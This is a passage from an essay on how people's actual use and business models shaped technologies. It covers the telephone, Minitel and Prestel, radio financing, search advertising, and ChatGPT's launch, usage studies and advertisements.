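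The companies also had a financial reason to disapprove of long chats. Where customers paid a flat rate for local calls, a long chat tied up the line and brought in no extra money. The companies may have understood that people liked chatting by telephone, but not wanted to provide it at that price.

AT&T stopped suppressing social calls in the 1920s. Fischer gives two reasons in the interview. One is that Americans were taking up the car much faster than the telephone, and the early car was largely for recreation. The other, which he considers more important, is that managers from fields such as marketing and journalism replaced those from the telegraph business. One of the new managers told a private conference that suppressing social calls had been like a car industry telling its customers not to drive on Sundays.

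The change was more gradual than this suggests. A California company quoted in Smithsonian magazine was already advertising the telephone in 1911 as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives. Fischer's conclusion that consumers alone made the telephone sociable also seems a little strong, given how heavily the companies later advertised family calls. But customers were clearly making social calls before the companies promoted them, so a forecaster in 1905 would have done better to study how customers used the telephone than to interview the companies' managers.

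### Minitel and Prestel

Around 1980 several governments set up *videotex* systems, which sent pages of text and simple graphics over the telephone network to a screen. Britain's Prestel and France's Minitel used similar technology, and the French adapted their technical standard from the British one, according to Computer History Museum's *Minitel and Teletext*. Prestel never reached a mass market, but by the end of the 1980s every adult in France had access to Minitel.

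When Prestel opened in September 1979, British Telecom, the state-owned telephone company, expected it to provide ordinary households with news, shopping, banking and much else. British Telecom predicted 50,000 sets by 1979 but sold 7,000. Forecasters talked of 100,000 customers by 1980, but there were 10,000. Prestel's director hoped for a million sets by 1984, but by then there were about 24,000, 20,000 of them in businesses (Davenport, *The Viability of Viewdata as a Mass Medium*, 2023). TIME puts the total at about 60,000 subscribers by 1985, which would still be a small fraction of what the planners wanted.

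British Telecom had commissioned a good study of what people would do with Prestel, but it launched the service before the results were in. Researchers gave 1,550 volunteers a free adapted television for six months and interviewed them three times. About a quarter of the households thought they might keep the service afterwards, compared with 52% of the businesses. Homes made only 6% of the calls to Prestel's computers, according to a separate analysis. Households mostly thought the service was easy to use but an expensive luxury, since newspapers, radio and television already gave them most of the same information for less. Participants also asked for a way to send messages. British Telecom had promised one in its advertising, but for the first two years customers could do little more than fill in forms to ask about products. The messaging service that followed worked only between people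 connected to the same computer.

The French telephone authority, by contrast, lent out basic terminals free of charge, and justified the cost partly by the paper that an electronic telephone directory would save. *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (Hart, 1988) reports that 1.3 million terminals were in operation by the end of 1985, about 1.15 million of them on free loan.

| | Prestel | Minitel |
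|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 1979 | Trials from 1981, national roll-out from 1983 |
| Cost of the equipment | £200 for an adapter, or £450 to £1,500 for a new set (1981) | Nothing for the basic terminal |
| Main reason to try it | Many kinds of information and services | The telephone directory |
| Who ran the computers holding the services | British Telecom | Each service provider |
| How customers paid | Subscription, telephone time, computer time and charges for some pages | One charge on the telephone bill |
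| Messages between users | Limited, and about two years after launch | A user improvised them during an early trial |

The example in the last row began in Strasbourg, where a regional newspaper was running a trial, called Gretel, to see whether people would use databases. Rheingold interviewed Michel Landaret, who ran the trial, in *Telematique and Messageries Roses*. New users often got confused, so Landaret's team let staff send a message directly to a user's screen and receive a reply. Somebody worked out how to use this help system to talk to friends. Le Roux (1994), an early user, says it was a hacker visiting a friend, and that Landaret told the technicians to watch and not interfere as long as the system was safe. The team then made messaging between users a proper feature.

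Six months later, people were spending 700 hours a day connected to Gretel. A trial near Paris that offered information but no messages recorded 100 to 300 hours a day. The two trials had different users, and probably different numbers of users, so messages may not explain the whole gap. But similar things happened elsewhere. Four medical graduates started a Minitel service that summarised journal articles for doctors, and gave their own friends access to a small conferencing system. Le Roux recalls that friends of friends soon filled the lines, and the doctors who were paying for the service couldn't get through. The founders opened it to everyone and made a fortune running it as a chat service.

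Henri de Maublanc, a former executive at the telephone authority, told Rheingold that the designers of the national system resisted selling their giant database as a way for people to communicate. When he proposed it, "they said I was crazy". Once the authority allowed chat services, they quickly outgrew all the others. Many were erotic, and some hired young men to pose as women and keep customers typing. Nobody had planned for the harms either. One user, whom Landaret called Gretel's first addict, was online for 520 of the 720 hours in a month, and one two-month bill came to more than $25,000.

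Minitel seems to have been a serious information service as well as a chat system, so it is easy to exaggerate how completely chat took over. Hart reports that roughly 40% of Minitel's traffic concerned banking or financial data and 20% concerned news. Those figures come from a presentation to a sales meeting of one of the terminal manufacturers, which had an obvious interest in making the system look respectable. By another count, games and messages made up 42% of traffic in 1985. The three shares add to 102%, so the two counts can't both be right unless they measure traffic differently.

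The messages probably contributed to the difference between the two countries, but France also had free terminals, simple billing and thousands of independent services. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* emphasizes the independent services, because entrepreneurs could run a service on any computer they liked, while Prestel kept all its pages on the operator's machines. Hart thinks the free terminals were probably the most important single reason. With only two countries and this many differences, we can't separate the causes. Prestel's users did take to messages once they had a decent mailbox, which suggests that the British wanted to talk to each other as much as the French did. The two systems differed in how soon they let people do this and how many others they could reach.

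### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but the underlying capability was older. In 2020 OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. A user who typed a question might get an answer or a list of similar questions, since both are plausible continuations. Other companies built products on models of this kind, such as tools for writing advertisements and completing a programmer's code.

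OpenAI then trained its models to follow instructions, using a method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes in three steps. First, people wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the researchers used the second model's scores as a reward for training the first. Human judges preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A lot of the gain in usefulness therefore came from training the model to do what people asked.

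ChatGPT added training on dialogues and a simple web page where anyone could use it for free. It also kept track of the conversation, so a user who didn't like an answer could say what was wrong with it.

Two rough comparisons suggest that ChatGPT needed both its instruction training and its free chat page. OpenAI had offered models trained to follow instructions to its paying customers since January 2022, and the public barely noticed. In August 2022 Meta gave Americans free access to BlenderBot 3, a less capable chatbot, and it didn't catch on either. This evidence is thin, since the products also differed in other ways, including how good the underlying models were.

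OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the company announced it with a blog post and one tweet from its chief executive, and called it a "low-key research preview". Liam Fedus, a scientist there, recalled that it couldn't do arithmetic. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the staff saw it as a preview of a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and as a way to collect feedback on its flaws. Willison (2023) quotes a press report that some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president later tweeted that a million people had used it within five days.

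The people who built ChatGPT knew that the capability had arrived, and they understood what the model could do better than almost anyone. Yet even their highest estimate of how many people would want it in this form was too low by a factor of ten. To somebody who had worked with similar models for two years, ChatGPT was a modest improvement with embarrassing faults. Most of the public had never used a language model directly, so they were comparing it with having nothing like it.

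### What people use chatbots for

The best-known account of what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, a team of economists from OpenAI and several universities. They took a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and had a language model sort messages from them into categories, so that no person had to read them. In mid-2025 the largest categories were:

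| Category | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and ideas | About 29% |
| Seeking information | About 24% |
| Writing, including editing the user's own text | About 24% |

Only about 4% of messages were about computer programming, and about 2% were about relationships and personal reflection. The 2% figure is surprisingly low given how much people discuss companion chatbots, though many of those are separate products that the study didn't cover.

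In the year from mid-2024, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to more than 70%. Describing ChatGPT as mainly a writing tool for offices would have been roughly right at the start of that year but out of date by the end.

Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, publishes its own usage studies, the Anthropic Economic Index. The September 2025 edition covered a million conversations from Claude's consumer app and a million exchanges from businesses that connect to Claude through its programming interface. Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 36% of use in the app and 44% among the businesses. Businesses handed over a whole task, rather than working through it with the model, in about 77% of their use, compared with about half of the use in the app.

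Coding took about 4% of messages on one chatbot and more than a third of use on another, although both companies' models could write code well. Some of the gap comes from the categories, because Anthropic matches each conversation to a list of tasks from real occupations, and a person planning a birthday party may be counted under event planning. But this can't explain most of a ninefold difference. The two products have also attracted different users. A forecaster who knew only what the models could do could not have predicted the difference.

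Both studies have large gaps. The ChatGPT study covered only consumer accounts, so it missed companies' accounts and every product built on OpenAI's programming interface. It also left out users who said they were under 18 or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their conversations. Students and people with sensitive problems may well be over-represented among those missing. Counting messages also gives a question about a recipe the same weight as one about a cancer diagnosis. Both sets of figures are more than a year old and predate the big growth in agents during 2026. An agent may work for hours on a single request, so message counts are becoming a worse measure of what the technology is doing.

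### Whether a forecaster could have known whom to believe

One objection to these stories is that somebody usually did foresee the use. Maublanc argued for chat on Minitel, and American engineers knew that families might want video recorders. Rosenberg gives the example of David Sarnoff, who imagined music and news on the radio in every home while radio's inventor was thinking about messages to ships. Perhaps planners only needed to listen better to such people.

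If enough people guess what a new technology will be used for, somebody will nearly always be right. Suppose it has ten possible main uses, all equally likely, and 20 people each pick one at random. The chance that they all miss is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them can later claim to have foreseen the main use, despite having only guessed. But someone deciding beforehand which of the 20 to believe would have only a 10% chance of choosing correctly.

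Real forecasters know something, but it is hard to tell from the outside which of them know more. Expertise is a poor guide, as Wise found with the predictions of 1890–1940. Aiken would have been the natural person to ask about computers, and OpenAI's own staff the natural people to ask about ChatGPT, but both were badly wrong.

A forecaster can also be worth believing on one part of the question and not on another. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) discusses the historian Jill Lepore's reading of a set of forecasts from 1968. Lepore concluded that people had invented most of the machines the forecasters expected, but that most of these had wildly different consequences from those predicted. One of the forecasters, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, correctly predicted that sending pictures and text and controlling distant computers would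 become almost as universal as the telephone, then wrote that he couldn't guess what this would do to the world. His forecast was better calibrated than the one his colleagues were about to make for the Picturephone.

A forecast can also be wrong about the product but right about other things. A 1982 report on electronic information services assumed that videotex and a similar system called teletext would be in general use by the end of the century. They weren't, but a Pew Research Center writer looking back at the report was impressed by how much else it got right.

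Some of the people who forecast correctly were also able to make their forecasts come true. Sarnoff went on to run RCA, and the Japanese companies that believed in a home video recorder had the factories to build one. Investors therefore have reason to consider a forecaster's ability to act on a forecast as well as the forecast itself. Doing so helps much less when several powerful companies are each pushing a different form of a technology.

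The most useful evidence in these cases came from watching people use each technology. The telephone manager's survey of 1909, the messages on Gretel and the Prestel trial all indicated what people would use the technology for while the planners were still committed to a different use. Gathering this evidence required no special foresight, and managers who could have acted on the telephone and Prestel figures had access to them.

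Early users can also mislead forecasters. AT&T's regular Picturephone users liked seeing each other's faces, but they were mostly AT&T staff. In a sample of requests that OpenAI's customers sent before ChatGPT existed, Ouyang and colleagues classified about 46% as asking for a piece of text and only about 8% as chat. Anyone who extrapolated from those customers, many of whom were developers, would have expected a writing tool rather than a chatbot.

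Such evidence is more convincing when it goes against its likely bias. Bell's staff had good reason to like the Picturephone, so AT&T could learn very little from their enthusiasm. The Prestel volunteers had chosen to take part and paid nothing for their sets, which should have made them keener than the average household, yet almost half of the homes said they would give the service up.

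## How the way a technology is paid for shapes what it becomes

Watching early users can show what people want from a technology, but somebody still has to pay for it. A *business model* is the way a product earns money, such as subscriptions, advertising, charges per use or sales to firms. Often the payer is not the user, which gives the company a reason to design the product partly for the payer. Radio is a good case study because Britain and the United States began broadcasting at about the same time with the same technology but chose different payers.

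### Who would pay for American radio

In 1898 the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested that wireless signals could be useful for "shouting" a message to many receivers at once. White's *Financing Radio Broadcasting (1898-1927)* quotes a London weekly, *The Electrician*, which objected that "no one wants to pay for shouting to the world" when non-subscribers could listen for free. Guglielmo Marconi thought a news agency could solve this by transmitting on a frequency that only its subscribers' sets could receive, but he badly underestimated how easily other people could tune in.

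The problem became urgent once stations were broadcasting speech and music to the public. By the end of 1922 there were more than 500 American stations, and most sold no airtime. Radio manufacturers, newspapers and department stores ran them for publicity, and musicians performed for nothing because broadcasting was a novelty. Kaempffert (1922), in *Who Will Pay for Broadcasting?*, put the cost of running a station at $2,000 to $10,000 a month, and asked whether a manufacturer would keep paying after it had sold all the sets its area would buy. He also expected musicians to start asking for money.

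They soon did, and so did music publishers. *Selling Radio* (Smulyan, 1994) quotes a Midwestern station manager who complained in July 1924 that his station had spent about $50,000 in twelve months and hadn't received a dollar in cash. He felt he had invested too much to stop.

In the early 1920s people suggested many ways to pay for broadcasting:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
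|---|---|---|
| Tax or licence fee | The government charges people who own sets and funds the stations | Many Americans distrusted government control of radio |
| Manufacturers' levy | Companies that make sets contribute a share of their sales | Companies that refused would benefit anyway |
| Donors | A rich person or a city supports a station, as Andrew Carnegie had supported libraries | The station needs money every month, indefinitely |
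| Coin-operated sets | The station scrambles its signal, and a coin unscrambles it | It required new equipment in every home |
| Wired subscription | Programmes travel along telephone or power lines to paying homes | Many farms had no electricity |
| Stations for hire | Anybody with a message rents time on the air | Listeners might hate the advertisements |

The levy on set sales appealed to David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which sold sets made by General Electric and Westinghouse. But a family that bought a set in 1922 would still be listening in 1925 without paying more, so the levy would depend on sales continuing to grow. Critics also suspected that RCA would end up controlling the stations. The coin-operated set was a better idea than it looked at the time, since cable and satellite companies later scrambled their signals and charged people to watch.

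AT&T announced in February 1922 that it would rent out airtime, which it called "toll broadcasting". This was a natural idea for a company that already charged people to use its lines. Its New York station, WEAF, broadcast its first paid programme that August, a 15-minute talk promoting an apartment complex. White points out that a car company had already sponsored a programme in Massachusetts in April. At first WEAF had trouble finding customers, since other New York stations would broadcast the same material for free.

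Herbert Hoover, who oversaw radio as Secretary of Commerce, disliked radio advertising. In 1922 he said it was inconceivable that the country would let radio "be drowned in advertising chatter". Two years later he warned that there would be no radio left if a president's speech became "the meat in the sandwich of two patent medicine advertisements".

Hoover disliked licence fees even more, because he thought they would be hard to collect and would give the government too much influence. In *The American System*, Dempsey reports that several of the surviving letters to Hoover asked for a licence fee and none opposed one. People who write to a cabinet secretary aren't a representative sample, but the letters suggest that a fee was at least politically possible. Dempsey thinks advertising took hold while Hoover waited for a solution that avoided both advertising and government control.

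In May 1924 the magazine *Radio Broadcast* offered $500 for the best plan to pay for broadcasting, and more than 800 people entered. *Who Is to Pay for Broadcasting and How?* (1924) sets out the winning entry, by H. D. Kellogg Jr. of Pennsylvania. He proposed a tax of $2 on each vacuum tube and 50 cents on each crystal, which did the tube's job in cheaper sets. Expensive sets had more tubes, and tubes wore out with use, so people would pay roughly according to how good their radio was and how much they listened.

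Kellogg assumed that there were 4 million sets with two tubes each and 6 million crystal sets. The tax would bring in $16 million from tubes and $3 million from crystals, leaving $18 million after $1 million in collection costs. Earlier that year Hoover had estimated that American broadcasting cost $5 million a year, so Kellogg's plan would have raised more than three times what stations were spending. But the magazine's editors pointed out beside the winning entry that the plan needed a federal bureau of broadcasting, which they expected both the public and the industry to resist.

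Advertising prevailed soon afterwards, because of a change in licensing and rising bills more than anyone's preferences. AT&T had claimed that its patents gave it control over who could sell airtime. In 1924 it settled a lawsuit against a New York station, and after that any station could sell advertisements if it paid for a licence. Stations had growing bills for performers, music rights and equipment. In 1925 a committee from RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse concluded that their companies couldn't keep broadcasting without selling advertisements.

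Smulyan adds a technical reason. Listeners wanted national programmes, and Sarnoff hoped to supply them from a few extremely powerful transmitters, which would have been cheap to run. But RCA's experimental 50-kilowatt transmitter was reliable only to about 100 miles. Connecting local stations by telephone wire worked, but the wires were expensive to rent. Smulyan insists that none of this was inevitable. That seems right, since a transmitter with a much longer range might have kept costs low enough for someone else to pay.

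Hoover's forecast that listeners would "disappear in disgust" was wrong, and audiences kept growing. In a 1925 survey by Atwater Kent, a radio manufacturer, only about one listener in four thought there was too much advertising, though the company sponsored programmes itself and so had a reason to want this result.

Advertisers soon had a large influence on what went on the air, because they bought blocks of time and filled them with their own programmes. Smulyan reports that broadcasters kept black entertainers off the air for fear of offending white listeners. Around 1928 the head of the American Tobacco Company, the biggest advertiser on the NBC network, tested the dance music he sponsored by dancing to it every week in the network's boardroom, and he made NBC's president dance too.

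The limits on radio advertising loosened gradually. In the mid-1920s a sponsor typically got little more than a mention of its name. In 1930 NBC's president told the Senate that he opposed "direct" advertising, by which he meant stating prices, but NBC allowed it a year later.

### Britain's licence fee

The British government required everybody with a radio to buy a ten-shilling licence each year. The chief engineer of the British Broadcasting Company (BBC) told Hoover's 1924 conference that the government kept five shillings and the BBC received the other five. He joked that everyone obeyed the law, but he thought the system worked well enough. *The Electrician* had been right that a broadcaster couldn't stop people from listening for free, so Britain charged them for owning a radio instead.

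The BBC carried no advertisements, and its first head, John Reith, wanted it to educate people as well as entertain them. An American station had to attract an audience for its sponsors, but the BBC received the same five shillings whether a family listened to a dance band, a lecture or nothing, so its managers could broadcast what they thought people ought to hear.

They could also ignore what people wanted. Reith kept the BBC's Sunday programmes solemn, and in the 1930s many British listeners spent their Sundays tuned to Radio Luxembourg and other stations on the Continent, which broadcast light music with advertisements.

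The two countries also organised broadcasting differently. The BBC had a monopoly and, from 1927, was a public corporation, while American stations competed with each other. A commercial monopoly might have been as solemn as the BBC, and competing stations that shared a licence fee might have been as light as NBC. We can't separate these causes using the historical record, but we can with a simple economic model.

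### Steiner's model of programme choice

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner published a model of how broadcasters choose programmes when advertisers pay. Suppose 80 listeners want programme A and 20 want programme B. Advertisers pay one unit per listener, and stations that broadcast the same programme split its audience equally. The stations choose one after another, and each picks the programme that earns it more.

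| Station | Earnings from A | Earnings from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | A |
| Second | 40 | 20 | A |
| Third | 26.7 | 20 | A |
| Fourth | 20 | 20 | Either |
| Fifth, if the first four chose A | 16 | 20 | B |

With three stations, all three broadcast A, and a fifth of the listeners get nothing. The third station doesn't help A's fans either, since they already had two stations to choose from.

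Now suppose that the listeners pay instead, and that B's fans would each pay 5 while A's fans would each pay 1. B is now worth 20 × 5 = 100 and A is worth 80, so the first station chooses B. The second chooses A, because 80 is more than half of 100. The technology and the audience's tastes haven't changed at all. Advertisers pay for the number of people listening, while a price also reflects how much each person cares. (This assumes that stations can stop people from listening for free, which was exactly what radio stations couldn't do.)

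The result is worse if running a station is expensive, say 25. Three stations can survive on advertising by broadcasting A, since they earn 26.7 each, but a fourth can't. No station will broadcast B, although its fans would have paid 100 between them. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Public Goods*, give a similar example of a town with two country music stations and no talk radio.

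The model makes the strong assumptions that listeners never settle for their second choice, don't mind advertisements, and don't care which of two similar stations they hear. Steiner concluded that a monopoly could serve listeners better than competition. A company that owned all three stations would gain nothing by competing with itself, so it would broadcast A on one and B on another and reach all 100 listeners.

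*The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) describes an objection that the economist Jack Beebe raised in 1977. If B's fans would listen to A when nothing else was on, the monopoly could reach everybody with A alone and would have no reason to offer B. Competing stations would eventually offer B, although with these numbers only the sixth station would clearly gain by it.

Steiner's model also ranks people's preferences without measuring their strength. The half of the example in which listeners pay belongs to a later model, from Spence and Owen's *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare* (1977). In that model, as Wildman and Owen summarise it in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, advertising works against programmes that have small audiences, that a few people want very much, or that are expensive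 to make. Charging viewers reduces these biases but doesn't remove them.

Anderson and Coate criticise earlier models for treating the number and price of advertisements as fixed. In their own model, broadcasters choose how many advertisements to carry, and viewers find them a nuisance. Anderson and Coate find that letting broadcasters charge viewers can leave society worse off. A fee shuts out people who would have enjoyed the programme and could have watched it at no cost to anyone.

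In this kind of model, even a free programme has a price. Anderson and Gabszewicz write the full price as the subscription plus the nuisance of each advertisement times the number of advertisements. If a viewer would pay 2 cents to avoid an advertisement and a free hour contains 15 of them, the full price of that hour is 30 cents.

There is some evidence that advertisers care about more than audience size. *Empirical Aspects of Advertiser Preferences and Program Content of Network Television* (Brown and Cavazos, 2003) studied 71 programmes from the American networks' 1995 season. After adjusting for the number of viewers and their age, income and other characteristics, it found that advertisers paid more for comedies and less for news magazines and police dramas. HBO, which viewers paid for directly, was deliberately making darker and more complicated programmes.

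This fits the theory well, but the prices were forecasts from a trade magazine, and the evidence about HBO came mainly from one *New Yorker* article. The finding still matters for AI, because with chatbots, too, only some subjects put people in a mood to buy things.

### Search engines and advertising

Sergey Brin and Larry Page were graduate students at Stanford when they described their new search engine, Google, in a 1998 paper. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, Google's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine paid to show phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to those advertisers. They also warned that such bias would be hard to detect, because even experts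 find it difficult to judge a search engine.

Google started selling advertisements two years later. It labelled them and kept them apart from the ordinary results, which advertisers couldn't buy. From 2002 it charged many advertisers only when somebody clicked, and ranked their advertisements by how often people clicked and how much the advertiser offered. Suppose one company offers $1 a click and 1% of people click, while another offers 40 cents and 5% click. Google expects to earn 1 cent each time it shows the first advertisement and 2 cents each time it shows the second, so it ranks the second higher despite the lower bid.

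Search advertising was a considerable improvement on radio advertising. A person who searches for "running shoes" has told the search engine what she wants, and the search engine earns more from an advertisement she finds useful. It can also answer a rare question without displacing a common one, whereas a radio station can broadcast only one program at a time. Brin and Page were therefore too pessimistic if they expected companies to buy their way into Google's ordinary results.

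Their more general worry has proved more accurate. Google gradually made its advertisements look more like ordinary results, for example by dropping the coloured background behind them in 2013. In 2016 it removed the column of advertisements on the right and began putting up to four above the results for some commercial searches. People then had to scroll further to reach the ordinary results, though those may have been as unbiased as before.

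In August 2024 a US federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He cited a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. This is mainly evidence about monopoly, because a search engine that charged a subscription could also let its results get worse if its customers had no alternative.

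### How advertisements came to ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at Harvard that he thought of advertisements as a last resort and found the combination of advertising and AI uniquely unsettling. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026.

*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes OpenAI's first ads as sponsored links with a small picture at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI chose each ad to match the topic of the conversation. Battelle thought the ads looked harmless enough, but they reminded him of Google's first ads 25 years earlier, and he expected a much more sophisticated system to follow within a few years.

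OpenAI built its ChatGPT advertising business in months. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* explains that businesses could buy advertisements themselves and pay by the click. *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the service in 31 more countries, still only for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were using it, and most campaigns paid by the click or used bids aimed at a result such as a sale. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion.

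The annualized figure of $1 billion is OpenAI's recent advertising revenue scaled up to a full year. The company was earning roughly $83 million a month from advertisements and had not yet earned $1 billion from them. Advertising was also a small part of its business, at 2.5% of the $40 billion in total annualized revenue given in the Korean news report *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (정, 2026).

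OpenAI said that more than a billion people used ChatGPT every week, so advertising was bringing in less than $1 a year per user. A Plus subscriber paying $20 a month brought in $240 a year. If advertising grew to $10 a year per user, a billion users would bring in $10 billion, or about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue if everything else stayed the same. The company would then have much more reason to design ChatGPT with advertisers in mind.

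OpenAI also had to pay for computing power every time ChatGPT answered, whereas an extra listener costs a radio station nothing. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power at an estimated cost of more than $9 billion. The company expected to spend $115 billion on capital projects by 2029. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, so having many of them was a large expense as well as an opportunity.

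In 2024, Altman's dislike of advertising was only weak evidence that ChatGPT would not carry it, because Hoover, Brin and Page had disliked advertising too, and radio and Google came to rely on it anyway. Those are both cases where advertising was adopted, though, and some popular services do without it. Wikipedia is one of the most popular websites in the world and still relies on donations. But volunteers write Wikipedia, which keeps its costs small for its size, while ChatGPT is expensive to run.

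When Altman called advertising "a last resort", he implied a condition for using it, and a forecaster could have estimated how likely that condition was. Suppose she had given a 70% chance that OpenAI would need more money from its free users by the end of 2026, and had put the chance of advertisements at 80% if it needed the money and 20% if it didn't (these numbers are invented). Her overall forecast would have been 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. Thinking about OpenAI's costs would have helped her more than thinking about whether Altman was sincere.

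### Subscriptions, business customers and metered use

OpenAI earns most of its money from subscriptions for individuals, plans for businesses, and fees that developers pay based on how much text their software sends to its models and receives back. Each of these gives the company a different reason to change the product.

| Way of paying | What earns the company more | What this predicts | What companies had done by late 2026 |
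|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More people, and more questions about things to buy | A good free version that helps people shop | OpenAI put advertisements on its free and cheapest plans and let shops supply lists of products |
| Flat subscription | More subscribers who each use it less | Attractive extra features, with limits on heavy use | OpenAI and Anthropic sold several plans at different prices, with limits on use |
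| Charge per use | More tasks, and longer ones | Reliable tools for developers, and cheaper models for simple work | Both companies sold models at a range of prices through programming interfaces |
| Contracts with firms | More employers who sign up | Security, privacy and controls for managers | Both companies sold business plans with these features |

Under an ordinary subscription, a user who asks a chatbot for twice as much work costs the company more but pays nothing extra. The company therefore has a reason to discourage heavy use, just as flat rates for local calls gave telephone companies a reason to discourage long chats. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic put weekly limits on its subscribers because a small number of them were using its coding tool almost constantly. A company that charges by use has the opposite incentive. It might even profit from a model that gives needlessly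 long answers, although developers can see their bills and switch to a competitor.

The user and the payer can be different people even without advertising. An employer that buys a chatbot for its staff, for example, may want records of what they ask it, which the staff may not want kept. Subscriptions come closest to making the user and the payer the same person.

Anthropic said in late 2025 that about 80% of its revenue came from business customers. In February 2026, just before OpenAI's test began, it promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. The product roughly fits this customer base, since the 2025 usage studies found that coding made up a far larger share of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's.

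The influence between payer and product probably ran both ways. Claude's skill at programming attracted companies that wanted it, and their money gave Anthropic a reason to improve that skill further. OpenAI also sells coding agents to businesses, and how far these spread depends heavily on how well they fit into programmers' existing work. A promise to avoid advertisements is also much easier to keep when most revenue comes from companies that would never have seen them.

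Steiner's model applies only partly to chatbots. A radio station can broadcast only one program at a time, but a chatbot can help one person choose a mattress while it helps another understand a rare disease. Advertising therefore won't leave the second person with nothing, but it could affect which kind of help the company works hardest to improve.

Suppose a million people ask about mattresses, and each is worth 10 cents to advertisers and would pay 10 cents for a better answer. Another 50,000 ask about rare diseases, and each is worth nothing to advertisers but would pay $10. If advertisers paid, better mattress advice would bring in up to $100,000 and better medical advice would bring in nothing. If users paid, the figures would be $100,000 and $500,000. A company paid by its users would therefore have more reason to hire medical experts than the same company, with the same model, paid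 by advertisers.

A real subscription doesn't charge separately for each answer, so it reflects these differences less precisely. It also leaves out people who can't afford it. This is the best argument for advertising in ChatGPT, and OpenAI makes it. A person with a rare disease and no money may be much better off with a free chatbot that steers conversations toward advertised products than with an excellent one that costs $20 a month.

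### Whether advertisements affect ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI's reply to Brin and Page's worry is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says it labels them clearly and keeps them separate, that advertisers can't see private conversations, and that users can control personalisation. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said people rarely dismissed the advertisements. In August, the company said its measures of trust and relevance remained strong.

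These are OpenAI's own measures, and the August announcement gives no figures for them. Trust is also an imperfect test, because most users would have no way of noticing if advertisements slightly changed which products ChatGPT recommended. Brin and Page thought a biased search engine would be hard to catch for the same reason.

An outside researcher could do better by asking the same few thousand shopping questions on a free account and on a paid account without advertisements, then counting how often each recommended companies that advertise. The two plans may use different models, so answers from before February 2026 would help as a baseline. The comparison would still miss any influence that reached both plans, such as training the model on more shopping advice.

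OpenAI could keep its promise and advertising could still change ChatGPT. The promise covers what the chatbot says in its answers, but most of what changed at Google was around the results, including the number and placement of advertisements and how easily people could tell them from the results. Battelle noticed that OpenAI had kept the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. By August, OpenAI was planning to explore "more native" ways of doing this inside ChatGPT. A native advertisement usually takes the form of the material around it, which in a chatbot is conversation.

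## How competition for attention selects which products spread

Advertisers pay for people's time, which is in fixed supply. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in what Conversable Economist (2015) describes as an essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world. Reading or watching something uses up attention, so when there is more to read and watch, each item gets less.

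Suppose a million people each watch one-minute videos for an hour a day, a total of 60 million viewings a day. If people upload a million new videos a day and nobody watches the old ones, the average video gets 60 viewings. If AI tools raise the number of daily uploads to ten million, the average falls to six.

In an *attention market*, products compete for people's time, usually to sell that time to advertisers. Apps compete in it much as videos do. *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a guide to local events from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said he expected new apps to become much easier to launch, and that Meta would use its recommendation systems to find users for them. When a company launches an app a month, it isn't very hard to predict that it will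 try a particular kind of app, but it is much harder to predict which apps it will keep.

### How a company chooses between versions

A company that runs a feed or a chatbot records what people do, such as how often they open it, how long they stay and what they share. In an *A/B test*, the company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that does better on these measures. It can also use the records to train the system that ranks posts or writes replies. Selection then continues without anyone deciding each case.

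On the July 2026 call, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave the example of a change to how Meta ranks Reels, Instagram's short videos. The new ranking used a longer history of what each person had watched. It raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, with particularly strong gains in time spent and videos shared. Li called it the largest improvement to Reels ranking that Meta had ever shipped in one release.

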